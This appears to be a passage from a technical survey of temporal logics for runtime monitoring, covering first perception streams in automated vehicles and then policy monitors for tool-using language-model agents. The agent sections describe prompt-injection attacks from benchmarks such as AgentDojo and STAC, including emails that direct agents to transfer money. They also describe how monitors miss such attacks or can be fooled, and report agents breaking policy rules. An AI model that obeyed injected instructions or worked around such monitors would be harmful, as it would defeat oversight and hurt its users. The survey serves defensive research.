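Each event of a data word carries one value, but a camera frame contains a set of objects that changes as people and cars enter and leave the picture. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) defines a stream of timestamped frames. As in the earlier driving example, every object has an identifier, a class, a probability (here called its confidence) and a region, usually a bounding box. The identifiers come from a tracker, a program that recognises the same object in successive frames. Freeze LTL can only test whether two values are equal, but formulas about these streams also have to compare confidences, measure distances and test whether regions overlap.

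The usual scores for object detectors rate each frame separately, so they miss errors that appear only across frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point to the 2018 accident in Tempe involving an Uber test car. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing the pedestrian's classification, so the car could not predict where the pedestrian would go.

### One requirement in steps

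The fifth of the six requirements was that a pedestrian must not vanish between frames. A more exact version says that a pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.6 stays detected for the next five frames unless it reaches the image border. The formula has four parts:

1. `G ∀p@x (class(p) = ped ∧ conf(p) > 0.6 → …)` goes through all objects p in every frame. The addition `@x` freezes the frame. It stores the frame's number in x and keeps p's attributes as they were in that frame.
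2. `seen(p)` stands for `∃q (q = p ∧ class(q) = ped)`. It is true in a later frame if some pedestrian q there has the same identifier as p.
3. `edge(p)` is true if the object with p's identifier has a box within 10 pixels of a side of the image.
4. `frame − x ≤ 5` is true up to five frames after the frozen one.

The whole requirement is

`G ∀p@x (class(p) = ped ∧ conf(p) > 0.6 → ¬(¬edge(p) U (¬seen(p) ∧ frame − x ≤ 5)))`

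The part after the arrow forbids p to be missing from any of the next five frames without having reached the border first.

The formula needs quantifiers because the number of pedestrians has no fixed limit. It uses geometry only in `edge`. The frozen frame number marks the start of the five frames, though five nested "next" operators could also count them. Freezing matters more when a formula compares an attribute with its own earlier value. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues require that an object's confidence not fall by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops.

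MFOTL could also express the pedestrian rule, with frame numbers as timestamps, if a program added to every frame a table of all objects at the border. In the logics below, the formula itself can express the geometry.

A monitor for this rule needs little memory. For each pedestrian, it stores the number of the last frame in which the confidence was above 0.6 and the box was away from the border, and it deletes this number when the pedestrian reaches the border. If the pedestrian's identifier is missing from any of the five frames after the stored one, the monitor reports a violation.

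The rule compares detections only with one another, so checking it requires no labeled images. For the same reason, a detector can miss a pedestrian entirely without violating the rule.

### From attributes to regions

Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018. *PerceMon* (2021), which presents an online monitor for perception systems, describes TQTL as a logic that can freeze a frame, quantify over the objects in it, and refer to their identifiers, classes and confidences. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) gives a typical requirement: an object classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7 must still be classified as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in the next five frames.

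`G ∀p@x (class(p) = cyclist ∧ conf(p) > 0.7 → G(frame − x ≤ 5 → ∃q (q = p ∧ class(q) = cyclist ∧ conf(q) > 0.6)))`

The TQTL notation that Bensalem and colleagues describe records a bounding box for each object, but the logic has no operations on regions, so it cannot express that one object hides another.

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced, adds these operations. An STPL formula can take the intersection, union or complement of boxes, measure the area of the result, and test whether it is empty. The following formula requires each object's box to overlap its own box in the next frame:

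`G ∀p@x X ∀q (q = p → nonempty(box(p) ∩ box(q)))`

Here X counts as true in the last frame. Because `@x` has frozen the earlier frame, `box(p)` is the old box and `box(q)` is the new one. If the camera takes enough frames per second, ordinary movement satisfies the formula, and an object that jumps across the image violates it.

STPL also has temporal operators that produce regions. `Gˢ box(p)` is the set of points that p's box covers in every frame from now on. Requiring this set to be non-empty is stricter than `G nonempty(box(p))`, which allows the box to be in a different place in each frame. Formulas can also test the number of frames since x, modulo a constant, so STPL can express the rule about a checkpoint at every second step.

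Monitoring full STPL is PSPACE-hard, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues concentrate on formulas in which no variable occurs inside the scope of another freeze. Both formulas above have this form. The computation still grows quickly with the number of object variables, because the monitor may have to try every combination of objects. With three nested variables, 5 objects per frame give 125 combinations and 20 objects give 8,000. If regions are represented as lists of rectangles, the lists can grow exponentially under repeated set operations, whereas quadtrees, which divide the image into ever smaller squares, keep the computation polynomial. The released monitor works on recorded data.

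STPL cannot express uncertainty about identity, such as that two detections are probably the same person. Most of its example requirements assume that the tracker gives each object one unique identifier.

### Two pedestrians and a swapped identity

Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide and shows two pedestrians, one standing on the left and one walking towards the right border. The table gives the left and right sides of each box, followed by its confidence. All boxes have the same height and are well away from the top and bottom of the image.

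| Frame | Left pedestrian | Right pedestrian | Correct identifiers (left, right) | Swapped identifiers (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400–450, 0.8 | 900–960, 0.9 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 400–450, 0.7 | 930–990, 0.9 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 400–450, 0.5 | 935–995, 0.9 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | not detected | 940–1000, 0.9 | –, 2 | –, 1 |

With the correct identifiers, the pedestrian rule is false, so it detects the kind of error it should. Object 1 has a confidence of 0.8 in frame 0 and is missing from frame 3, although it has never been near the border.

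Now suppose the tracker swaps the two identifiers from frame 2 on. Object 1 is present in all four frames, first as the left pedestrian and then as the right one. Object 2 is missing from frame 3, but it was at the border in frame 1, so its absence does not violate the rule for any check that began in frame 0 or 1. A check that began in frame 2 could detect the loss, but none begins there because the confidence of object 2 is only 0.5. The rule is true, although the scene and the detections are the same as before.

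A swap can also cause a false alarm. If the right pedestrian leaves the image in frame 3 and the tracker gives identifier 2 in that frame to the left one, who is still in view, object 1 seems to have vanished from the middle of the picture.

The overlap formula detects the swap in the table because object 1's box jumps from 400–450 to 935–995. It would miss a swap between two people who pass each other, since their boxes overlap at that moment.

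Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest another way to avoid relying on identifiers, which is to replace "has the same identifier" with "has the same class and an overlapping box". The pedestrian rule is then false under both numberings, because no pedestrian in frame 3 overlaps the box 400–450. The new version can still be wrong, because in a crowd someone else's box may take the place of the lost one, and a fast pedestrian may no longer overlap their own box from five frames ago.

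### Robots, networks and recorded streams

Other spatial logics describe different kinds of scene. Two of them build on signal temporal logic (STL), which replaces propositions with inequalities over measured quantities, such as "speed below 14", and adds time bounds to the temporal operators.

SpaTiaL is for robots that handle objects. As *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), a work on translating ordinary instructions into the logic, explains, its atoms measure geometric relations between objects, such as distance, containment and alignment. A simple requirement of this kind is that a cup must always stay at least 2 centimetres from the edge of the table and must end up in a box at some point:

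`G(dist(cup, edge) ≥ 0.02) ∧ F inside(cup, box)`

Every atom has a robustness score, which is positive when the relation holds and grows with the safety margin. If the cup's closest distance is 5 centimetres, the first half scores 0.03, and if it is 1 centimetre, the score is −0.01. A planning program can use these scores to improve a movement before the robot makes it. The atoms assume that the exact position and orientation of each object are known. They also refer to particular objects, which suits a table with a known set of items better than a street where pedestrians come and go.

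Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL) describes a network of locations, for example cars that pass messages to their neighbours by radio. Formulas hold at a location and a time, and the logic has two spatial operators:

- `φ reach[0,300] ψ` holds at a location if some path of at most 300 metres leads from there to a location where ψ holds, and φ holds at every location before it.
- `escape[300,∞) φ` holds if one can get at least 300 metres away while passing only through locations where φ holds. *Monitoring Mobile and Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this as escaping from a region.

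*A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) points out that the reach operator measures the length of a path, while the escape operator measures the shortest distance between its two ends. On a ring road with six stations, each one kilometre from the next, a drive along five of the six gaps is five kilometres long but ends one kilometre from where it began. The distance is therefore five kilometres for reach and one for escape.

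*Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) derives further operators from these two, including "somewhere", "everywhere" and "surround". With "everywhere", one can require that whenever a car detects ice, all cars within 500 metres have a warning at some moment in the next two seconds:

`G(ice → F[0,2] everywhere[0,500] warned)`

STREL has no variables for objects, so it can require that a pedestrian is at one crossing and that a pedestrian is later at the next, but not that they are the same person.

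Spatial regular expressions search recorded or live streams for patterns. Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions*, combine ordinary regular expressions with formulas about single frames. Let `hidden` mean that the boxes of a pedestrian and a car overlap, and let `clear` mean that a pedestrian is present and no pedestrian's box overlaps a car's. The query

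`hidden⁺ · clear⁺ · hidden⁺`

finds stretches in which a pedestrian is behind or in front of a car for one or more frames, then clear of all cars, then overlapping a car again. A formula for one frame can refer to the same object several times, for instance to find a cyclist who is both in front of the car and on its left. But the variable is forgotten at the end of the frame, so the pedestrian in the last part of the query may be a different person from the one in the first. Swapping identifiers therefore does not affect the result, and neither does the loss of one pedestrian when another fits the pattern.

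| Logic | What formulas describe | Link between frames | Main cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQTL | objects with class and confidence | identifier | square of the number of frames, times the combinations of objects |
| STPL | the same objects and their regions | identifier or overlap | as for TQTL, times the cost of set operations |
| SpaTiaL | particular objects and their positions | name of the object | one evaluation of each atom per step |
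| STREL | locations in a network | location | path searches in the network at each step |
| Spatial regular expressions | objects within one frame | none | frames × transitions of the automaton × size of the frame formulas × objects per frame |

The complexity results for TQTL and STPL apply to the restricted formulas described above. The result for spatial regular expressions covers tests of attributes such as an object's class, and operations on boxes add to the complexity. A live search repeats the whole calculation backwards from each new frame, so Anderson and colleagues recommend limiting how far back a pattern may reach.

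### Results on detectors and driving data

Most published results for these logics come from recorded data. *SENTIL* (2026) reports on a monitoring tool that ran in a real car, but the tool used STL and a probabilistic extension of it, not one of the five logics above.

| Work | Data | Requirement or query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | SqueezeDet on six frames from KITTI | an object keeps its class | violated |
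| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | labels of 21 KITTI sequences | an object that vanishes far from the border must be behind another | inconsistent labels in 17 sequences |
| Anderson and colleagues | Woven Planet labels, 360 scenes | a pedestrian overlaps a cyclist | 62 matches |
| Anderson and colleagues | the same labels | a pedestrian overlaps a car, is clear, overlaps a car again | 336 matches |
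| *SENTIL* | two hours of driving | 60 formulas, including limits on lane position, following distance and acceleration | 23 violations |

KITTI is a public collection of driving recordings, and SqueezeDet is an object detector from 2017. In the six frames, one object keeps almost the same box from frame 1 to frame 2 but changes from cyclist to pedestrian, which is a real detector error. Its apparent second change of class, in frame 4, occurs because the identifier has moved to a narrower box that had a different number in frame 3. The researchers assigned these identifiers by hand and note that some are wrong. The pedestrian rule from the start of this section would also give a false alarm here by reporting pedestrian 4 as lost after frame 0, although frame 1 contains a pedestrian in almost the same place with the number 3.

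Some of the requirements hold on the six frames only because their conditions are never met. One limits what may happen after a pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8, which never occurs. Another requires that an object leaving the image on the right come back only from the right, but the mixed-up identifiers keep its condition from becoming true. Six frames are also too few to estimate how often a detector fails.

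The result on the KITTI labels is more substantial, but it concerns the work of the people who labelled the images. In one sequence of 390 images, the monitor took less than two seconds to find three frames in which the label "largely occluded" did not fit the other labels. Such errors matter because developers train and test detectors on these labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also give an example from nuScenes, another driving dataset, in which a car ahead newly appears in a frame, violating the requirement that a car driving towards the camera must already have been in the previous frame. The laser scanner had at first recorded no points on the car.

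A developer might collect these 62 stretches of the Woven Planet data as difficult training examples, because overlapping pedestrians and cyclists are easy to confuse. The matches in this data are not violations. The 336 matches for the second query may include some in which different frames match different pedestrians, and Anderson and colleagues recommend STPL for checking them. Their tool found more than 20,000 matches in under 0.3 seconds, and they also ran it on live data from a driving simulator.

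The tool in *SENTIL* evaluated its 60 formulas 85 times a second for two hours, or 612,000 times, always on time. In three of the 23 violations, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its limit while the car was merging into dense traffic. The monitor received object detections from the car's own software. Checking limits on the car's driving does not show whether that software had lost track of a pedestrian.

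In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) start from the images instead. They train a network to predict the robustness scores of a fixed list of atoms and use separate data to determine how far off the predictions may be. The monitor can then evaluate any formula from a certain class over these atoms without retraining. A second version predicts only the current scores and keeps track of past ones. It is easier to train, but its safety margins become large over long periods, so it may fail to confirm a requirement that holds. On recordings from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, the error bounds of both versions held as often as guaranteed.

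A fixed list of atoms still limits which requirements an engineer can write. If an engineer wants a rule about a robot dropping an object and no atom describes dropping, someone usually has to add a detector for it. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to avoid this step by defining predicates on a network's internal representation of the image.

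## Policies over data on records of language-model agents

Records of tool-using language models are easier to work with than camera images, because each tool call already has a name, arguments and a result. For a rule about refunds and order numbers, the log already contains both. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups wrote such rules in temporal logics and tested them on running agents or on recorded runs. Their systems differ mainly in where they keep the data.

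### Where the order number goes

The log `approve(17, 40)`, `approve(52, 90)`, `refund(17, 30)` satisfies the refund rule because a sufficient amount was approved earlier for the same order. Each system checks this differently.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which keeps propositional LTL and moves the data into the propositions. A proposition can test an argument of the current call, a counter, or a value that the monitor stored earlier under a fixed name. One of their examples requires an approval before any refund and limits the amount to 42 dollars:

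`(¬refund U approve) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)`

If the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars after an approval, `amount ≤ 42` is false and the monitor blocks the call. The formula ignores order numbers. To include them, the monitor can store the order number of each approval as `approved_order` and check

`G(refund → order = approved_order)`

On the log above, however, the approval for order 52 overwrites the number 17, and the monitor wrongly blocks the refund. ContrAgent's definition of a proposition also allows `covered`, from the section on MFOTL, if a program searches the whole history for a matching approval.

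Because the formulas remain propositional, ContrAgent can check a whole library of rules for contradictions before deployment, which no tool can do in general for MFOTL. The check treats comparisons as propositions and adds the arithmetic relations between them, for example that a count cannot be both at most 5 and above 7. It cannot account for what the code behind `covered` does.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use quantifiers, but each one ranges over a finite list of values that a program extracts from the trace. The software substitutes every value and checks the resulting formulas one by one. If `refunded` is the list of orders with a refund, the rule becomes

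`∀o ∈ refunded: ¬refund_now(o) U approve_now(o)`

In the log above, the list contains only 17, so the software checks one formula, which forbids refunds on order 17 until there is an approval for order 17. A later refund on order 52 would add a second formula. The engineer has to define `refund_now` and `approve_now` because AgentLTL's built-in test for a call with given arguments is true if such a call occurs anywhere in the trace.

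Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keep the values as variables in first-order logic. In the language of their system, Agent-C, the rule is

`Before(refund(order=o, amount=a), True, approve(order=p, amount=b), o == p && a <= b)`

While the model is writing a refund call, Agent-C translates the rule and the trace, including the new call, into first-order logic. An SMT solver then determines whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call before it runs. With open models, it goes back to the start of the call and has the model generate again from there. Commercial providers do not give access to token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt.

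The solver has to solve a type of satisfiability problem that is undecidable in general. Agent-C limits the solver to two minutes and accepts a call only if the solver returns a positive answer within that time. A timeout may therefore block a legal call, but it does not allow a forbidden one.

Agent-C's rules can also query the database behind the tools. In one of the policies that Kamath and colleagues tested, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account:

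`state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")`

The log does not need to contain the original payment method, because `state` looks it up. The second half only tests whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so on its own it would accept another customer's gift card.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses MFOTL and the existing monitor MonPoly. The refund rule keeps the form it had in the section on MFOTL, and MonPoly's tables hold the order numbers, amounts and ages. Of the four languages, only MFOTL has time bounds on its temporal operators. ContrAgent has a proposition for the time since an event. In AgentLTL and Agent-C, the 24-hour limit would require a user-defined predicate or a database query.

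### Blocking calls while the agent runs

SOPBench is a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains, such as a bank and a library. The procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. Xiao and colleagues ran the model gemini-2.5-flash on 40 tasks per domain:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
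|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of what the procedure permitted, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of it. With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent refused 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%.

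SOPBench suits this method well because every task comes with an explicit graph of constraints that one can turn into formulas. But when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, their library caught only 75.1%. Giving the monitor perfect information on its most influential proposition raised this to 75.4%, so they attribute the missed runs to missing rules. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

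Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent obeys a policy. The results for the 115 shop tasks include the following:

| Agent | Guard | Runs that obeyed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
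|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy its formulas, so it should comply perfectly if the formulas match the policy. The last column is more informative, because a guard could also reach 100% compliance by blocking every call. Agent-C did not do best in every case, since Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% of the 50 airline tasks with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C.

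In 17 further shop tasks, the customer pursued a goal that the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the harmful goal in 29.4% of these runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. The solver and the repeated attempts make Agent-C slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

### Rules as a score and as a reward

Most benchmarks for agents check only the final result. Elkoussy and Perez evaluate the agent's process, using the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. Their benchmark has 12 templates, which are procedures with loops, branches or lists to work through, at five levels of difficulty. The tools are simple functions on whole numbers with names such as `tool_a`, so the agent cannot guess what they do. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 tool calls.

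The evaluation covered seven models, with 360 runs each. Without blocking, average scores ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 versus 0.735) but answered far fewer tasks correctly (43.3% versus 94.4%).

Every model was weakest on the rules about the overall order of calls. This is partly because a program derives the benchmark's rules from a single reference run. An agent that makes the same calls in a different order therefore loses points even if the order doesn't affect the answer, as with two independent additions. The order does matter in some tasks, such as when a refund must follow an approval.

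Elkoussy and Perez then used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 300 simplified examples. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for a correct answer, and a quarter for similarity to the reference run.

| Test | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two procedures not in the training data (39 tasks) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
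| New tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The gains on new procedures and new names suggest that the model learned more than fixed sequences of calls. On the full benchmark, it also made 9.1 calls per task instead of 50.5. Half of the reward came from other sources, so the temporal rules may not account for all of the improvement. The result also covers only one small model, which still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branching.

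Quantifiers over the trace can also express the rule that an agent must not invent facts. Elkoussy and Perez require every identifier, file path and number in the final answer to appear in some tool output. They asked models where certain functions are defined in public Python projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. It probably remembered the projects from its training data. A stricter prompt raised compliance, mostly because the models refused more often, and an answer without identifiers automatically satisfies a "for all" rule.

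On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues scored 4,464 recorded conversations against 37 policy rules. In each of the three domains, Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome in all four attempts on between 25% and 60% of tasks. On every one of those tasks, it broke a rule in at least one attempt. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, it broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. If this rule is excluded, the shares of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts rise from zero to 59%, 26% and 19%. A single compliance figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules it includes and how serious they are.

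### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues checked agent runs recorded by earlier benchmarks against MFOTL rules, and did not run any agents themselves. Most of the runs come from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, where a tool result contains an instruction from the attacker, such as an email that tells the agent to send money to a certain account. AgentDojo records whether the attack succeeded. A second benchmark, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one.

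The five rules each require an earlier approval for one type of action:

1. deleting or cancelling something,
2. switching off a protection,
3. moving money,
4. sending data out,
5. operating a device or changing a configuration.

A refund moves money, so the generic version of the refund rule is

`G ∀c (financial(c) → O approval(c))`

In the STAC log, c is the number of the recorded attack, which separates the events of different attacks. For example, attack 395 consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The software drops the first two and turns the others into `approval(395)` and `destructive(395)`, so no rule fires. Any earlier call whose tool name contains a word such as "confirm" or "verify" counts as an approval, regardless of what it confirmed or who was responsible. Within one run, the rule is therefore no more precise than the LTL formula `G(refund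 → O approve)`.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful call in 347 of the attacks (71.8%). MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu flagged the same 347, which makes a programming error in the monitors unlikely. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second, so speed was not a problem.

STAC contains no harmless runs, so it cannot show how often the rules raise false alarms. AgentDojo has a few. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, there are 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs:

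| AgentDojo suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The last figure is based on only 123 harmless runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Across 22 models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

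In 52.4% of GPT-4o's successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which would leave time to intervene. The user's own task may have triggered some of these early alarms, because the rules also fire on ordinary transfers and emails. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking calls.

The results also depend on how the software sorts tools into the five types, which it does by searching their names for keywords. On 54 names that people had labelled by hand, it gave the correct main type for 47, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84. The first version used the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", to identify approvals. It therefore counted `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval, and inviting a colleague to a chat suppressed all later alarms in that run. It also classed some read-only tools as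 financial actions. Correcting these errors raised the share of attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%.

When Kekatos and colleagues used hand-made labels where available, the rules flagged 79.9% of attacks but also 43.9% of harmless runs. The better labels raised the false-alarm rate because some of the tools that the keywords had missed are also used in ordinary tasks.

### Binding the rule to the payee

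Two banking runs can contain the same three calls, `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the first, an email contains an invoice from a supplier, the account history shows earlier payments to that supplier, and the agent pays the invoice. In the second, the email comes from an attacker, and the agent sends money to an account that appears only in its text. Any rule about the type of action treats the two runs alike. A rule about the payee can separate them:

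`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

A payee counts as known if earlier account data in the run listed it as a sender or recipient. A similar rule for the workspace suite requires that the recipient of an email already appears in an address book, calendar entry or similar record. The results for GPT-4o, with one rule at a time, were:

| Suite | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
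|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace | any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace | unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, the payee rule detects fewer attacks than the first rule but removes nearly half of the false alarms. The first rule fired 1.8 times as often on successful attacks as on harmless runs. For the payee rule, the ratio was 2.9.

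The samples of harmless runs are very small. The improvement in banking comes from five runs and the improvement in workspace from two, and the confidence intervals before and after overlap widely. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled the harmless runs of all models in AgentDojo, which gave 700 runs for banking. Only the general rule fired in 75 of them, and the payee rule never fired alone. A statistical test gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³ that a result this lopsided would occur by chance.

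The zero was certain in advance, because the payee rule can fire only where the general rule also fires. The 700 runs are also not independent, since they come from 28 sets of model runs on much the same tasks. The size of the reduction is more informative. The median over 22 models was 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

The gain shrinks further when all five rules run together, because a harmless run without a suspicious payee may still trigger another rule. Replacing both general rules with their specific versions lowered the share of harmless runs flagged across all suites from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%. With 24.2% of harmless runs flagged, an assistant with 1,000 ordinary sessions a day would still cause about 240 false alarms daily.

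Xiao and colleagues report better results on AgentDojo. Their rule blocks an action with side effects if its target came from a tool output and is not among the task's legitimate targets. In a replay of GPT-4o's runs, the rule reduced the rate of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer harmless task. But they took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. A second version reduced the rate to 0.79%, but they derived its rules from the same attacks they tested it on, so the result does not show how the method would perform on new attacks.

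An attacker may also be able to tamper with the history that a monitor reads, so rules that depend on this history need authenticated records.

### Approvals and timestamps that the records lack

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, so the condition "unless there was an approval" never made a difference, and each generic rule fired whenever its type of action occurred. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords without any temporal logic would have given the same results.

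Better record-keeping alone would not help, because the user in AgentDojo writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything after that. STAC allows several messages from the user, but the user gave permission before the harmful call in only 3 of its 483 attacks.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes any data. Users wrote 7.08 messages per conversation on average. The agent attempted a change in 88.7% of the conversations, and a message giving permission came before the change in 52.5%. In roughly a third of all conversations, then, the agent attempted a change and either the user had not given permission or the search for permission phrases missed it. Approval rules could be tested properly on conversations like these, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure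 how many attacks the rules would detect.

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, a third benchmark in the study, also have no timestamps. Time limits, the feature that most clearly distinguishes MFOTL from the other three languages, therefore remained untested on real records. Kekatos and colleagues tested them on logs they had written themselves. Under a 24-hour limit, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and reported one after 48 hours as a violation. This test confirms that the rule works as intended, but it does not measure how often real agents break such limits.

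One proposal is that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval number, the action's object and recipient, and the system's state before and after the action.

### Harm in the content of a message

R-Judge consists of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The five generic rules did poorly on it, flagging 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm is in what the agent wrote, such as private information, false claims or dangerous advice. A rule that requires approval for sending an email does not check whether the email's text is true.

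ContrAgent did much better on the same records. It found 87.0% of the unsafe ones, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. This result counts against Kekatos and colleagues' suggestion that other rule-based checkers would do no better than theirs. The two sets of rules served different purposes, though. Kekatos and colleagues chose five rules that should apply to any agent and dropped the arguments of calls. Xiao and colleagues built theirs from R-Judge's own list of risk types, and ContrAgent's propositions can search the text of messages and tool results for patterns. It is unclear how well such rules would work on records from another source. In the records that ContrAgent missed, the harm again depended on meaning.

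### How an agent reacts to a block

A replay shows whether a rule would have fired, but not what the agent would have done next, because the recording contains only what happened without intervention. After the monitor blocks a transfer, a live agent might ask the user for confirmation, repeat the call, look for another tool or give up. Xiao and colleagues end each AgentDojo replay at the first block and count the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. Counting the attack as stopped may be too optimistic, because the agent could carry out the same instruction in another way, and counting the task as failed may be too pessimistic, because the agent could recover and finish it.

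Live experiments show that the response to a rule violation affects how well an agent performs. Elkoussy and Perez enforced the same rules in two ways. With "block-and-warn", the agent received a warning and could try something else, but if it immediately repeated the identical call, the call went through. With "soft-block", the run ended after three violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 with block-and-warn and 0.530 with soft-block. Block-and-warn improved the scores of five of the seven models and slightly lowered those of the other two, which had scored highest without enforcement. Replaying recorded runs could not have predicted these differences, because the recordings would have been the same for both methods.

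Agents also sometimes don't retry after a block, even when they can. In the healthcare tasks of SOPBench, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent because the agent received the explanation for a block but did not try again.

Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping a run can itself cause harm. If a monitor ends a session after the agent has cancelled an order but before it has paid the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The arithmetic tools in their experiments have no lasting effects, so the experiments could not measure this harm.

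## How a proposition gets its truth value from observations

The last of the six requirements, no refund without the customer's consent, is easy to write in LTL, but it is hard to determine from the customer's messages whether `consented` is true.

The true labelling function gives the propositions that hold in a state of the world. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) uses a version that labels steps from one state to the next instead of single states. A monitor cannot apply the true function because it has only observations, such as messages or camera frames, so it uses an estimated labelling function that maps observations to propositions. Where the two functions differ, the monitor can give a wrong verdict even if it evaluates the formula correctly.

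Specifications differ in which function they refer to. Bensalem and colleagues describe a language in which `pedestrian(x)` means that x really is a pedestrian. In Timed Quality Temporal Logic, an object's class is whatever the detector reported. `G(pedestrian → X brake)` requires the car to brake at the next step whenever a pedestrian is actually there under the first reading, but only when the detector reports one under the second, so a car whose detector never reports a pedestrian satisfies the second.

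### Four sources of labels

| Source | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logged field | a gripper reading above 0.5 means "holding an object" | the gripper has closed on nothing |
| Text pattern | "I agree" in a message means `consented` | "I agree that this took far too long" |
| Learned classifier | a network reports a pedestrian in a camera frame | the network misses people in the dark |
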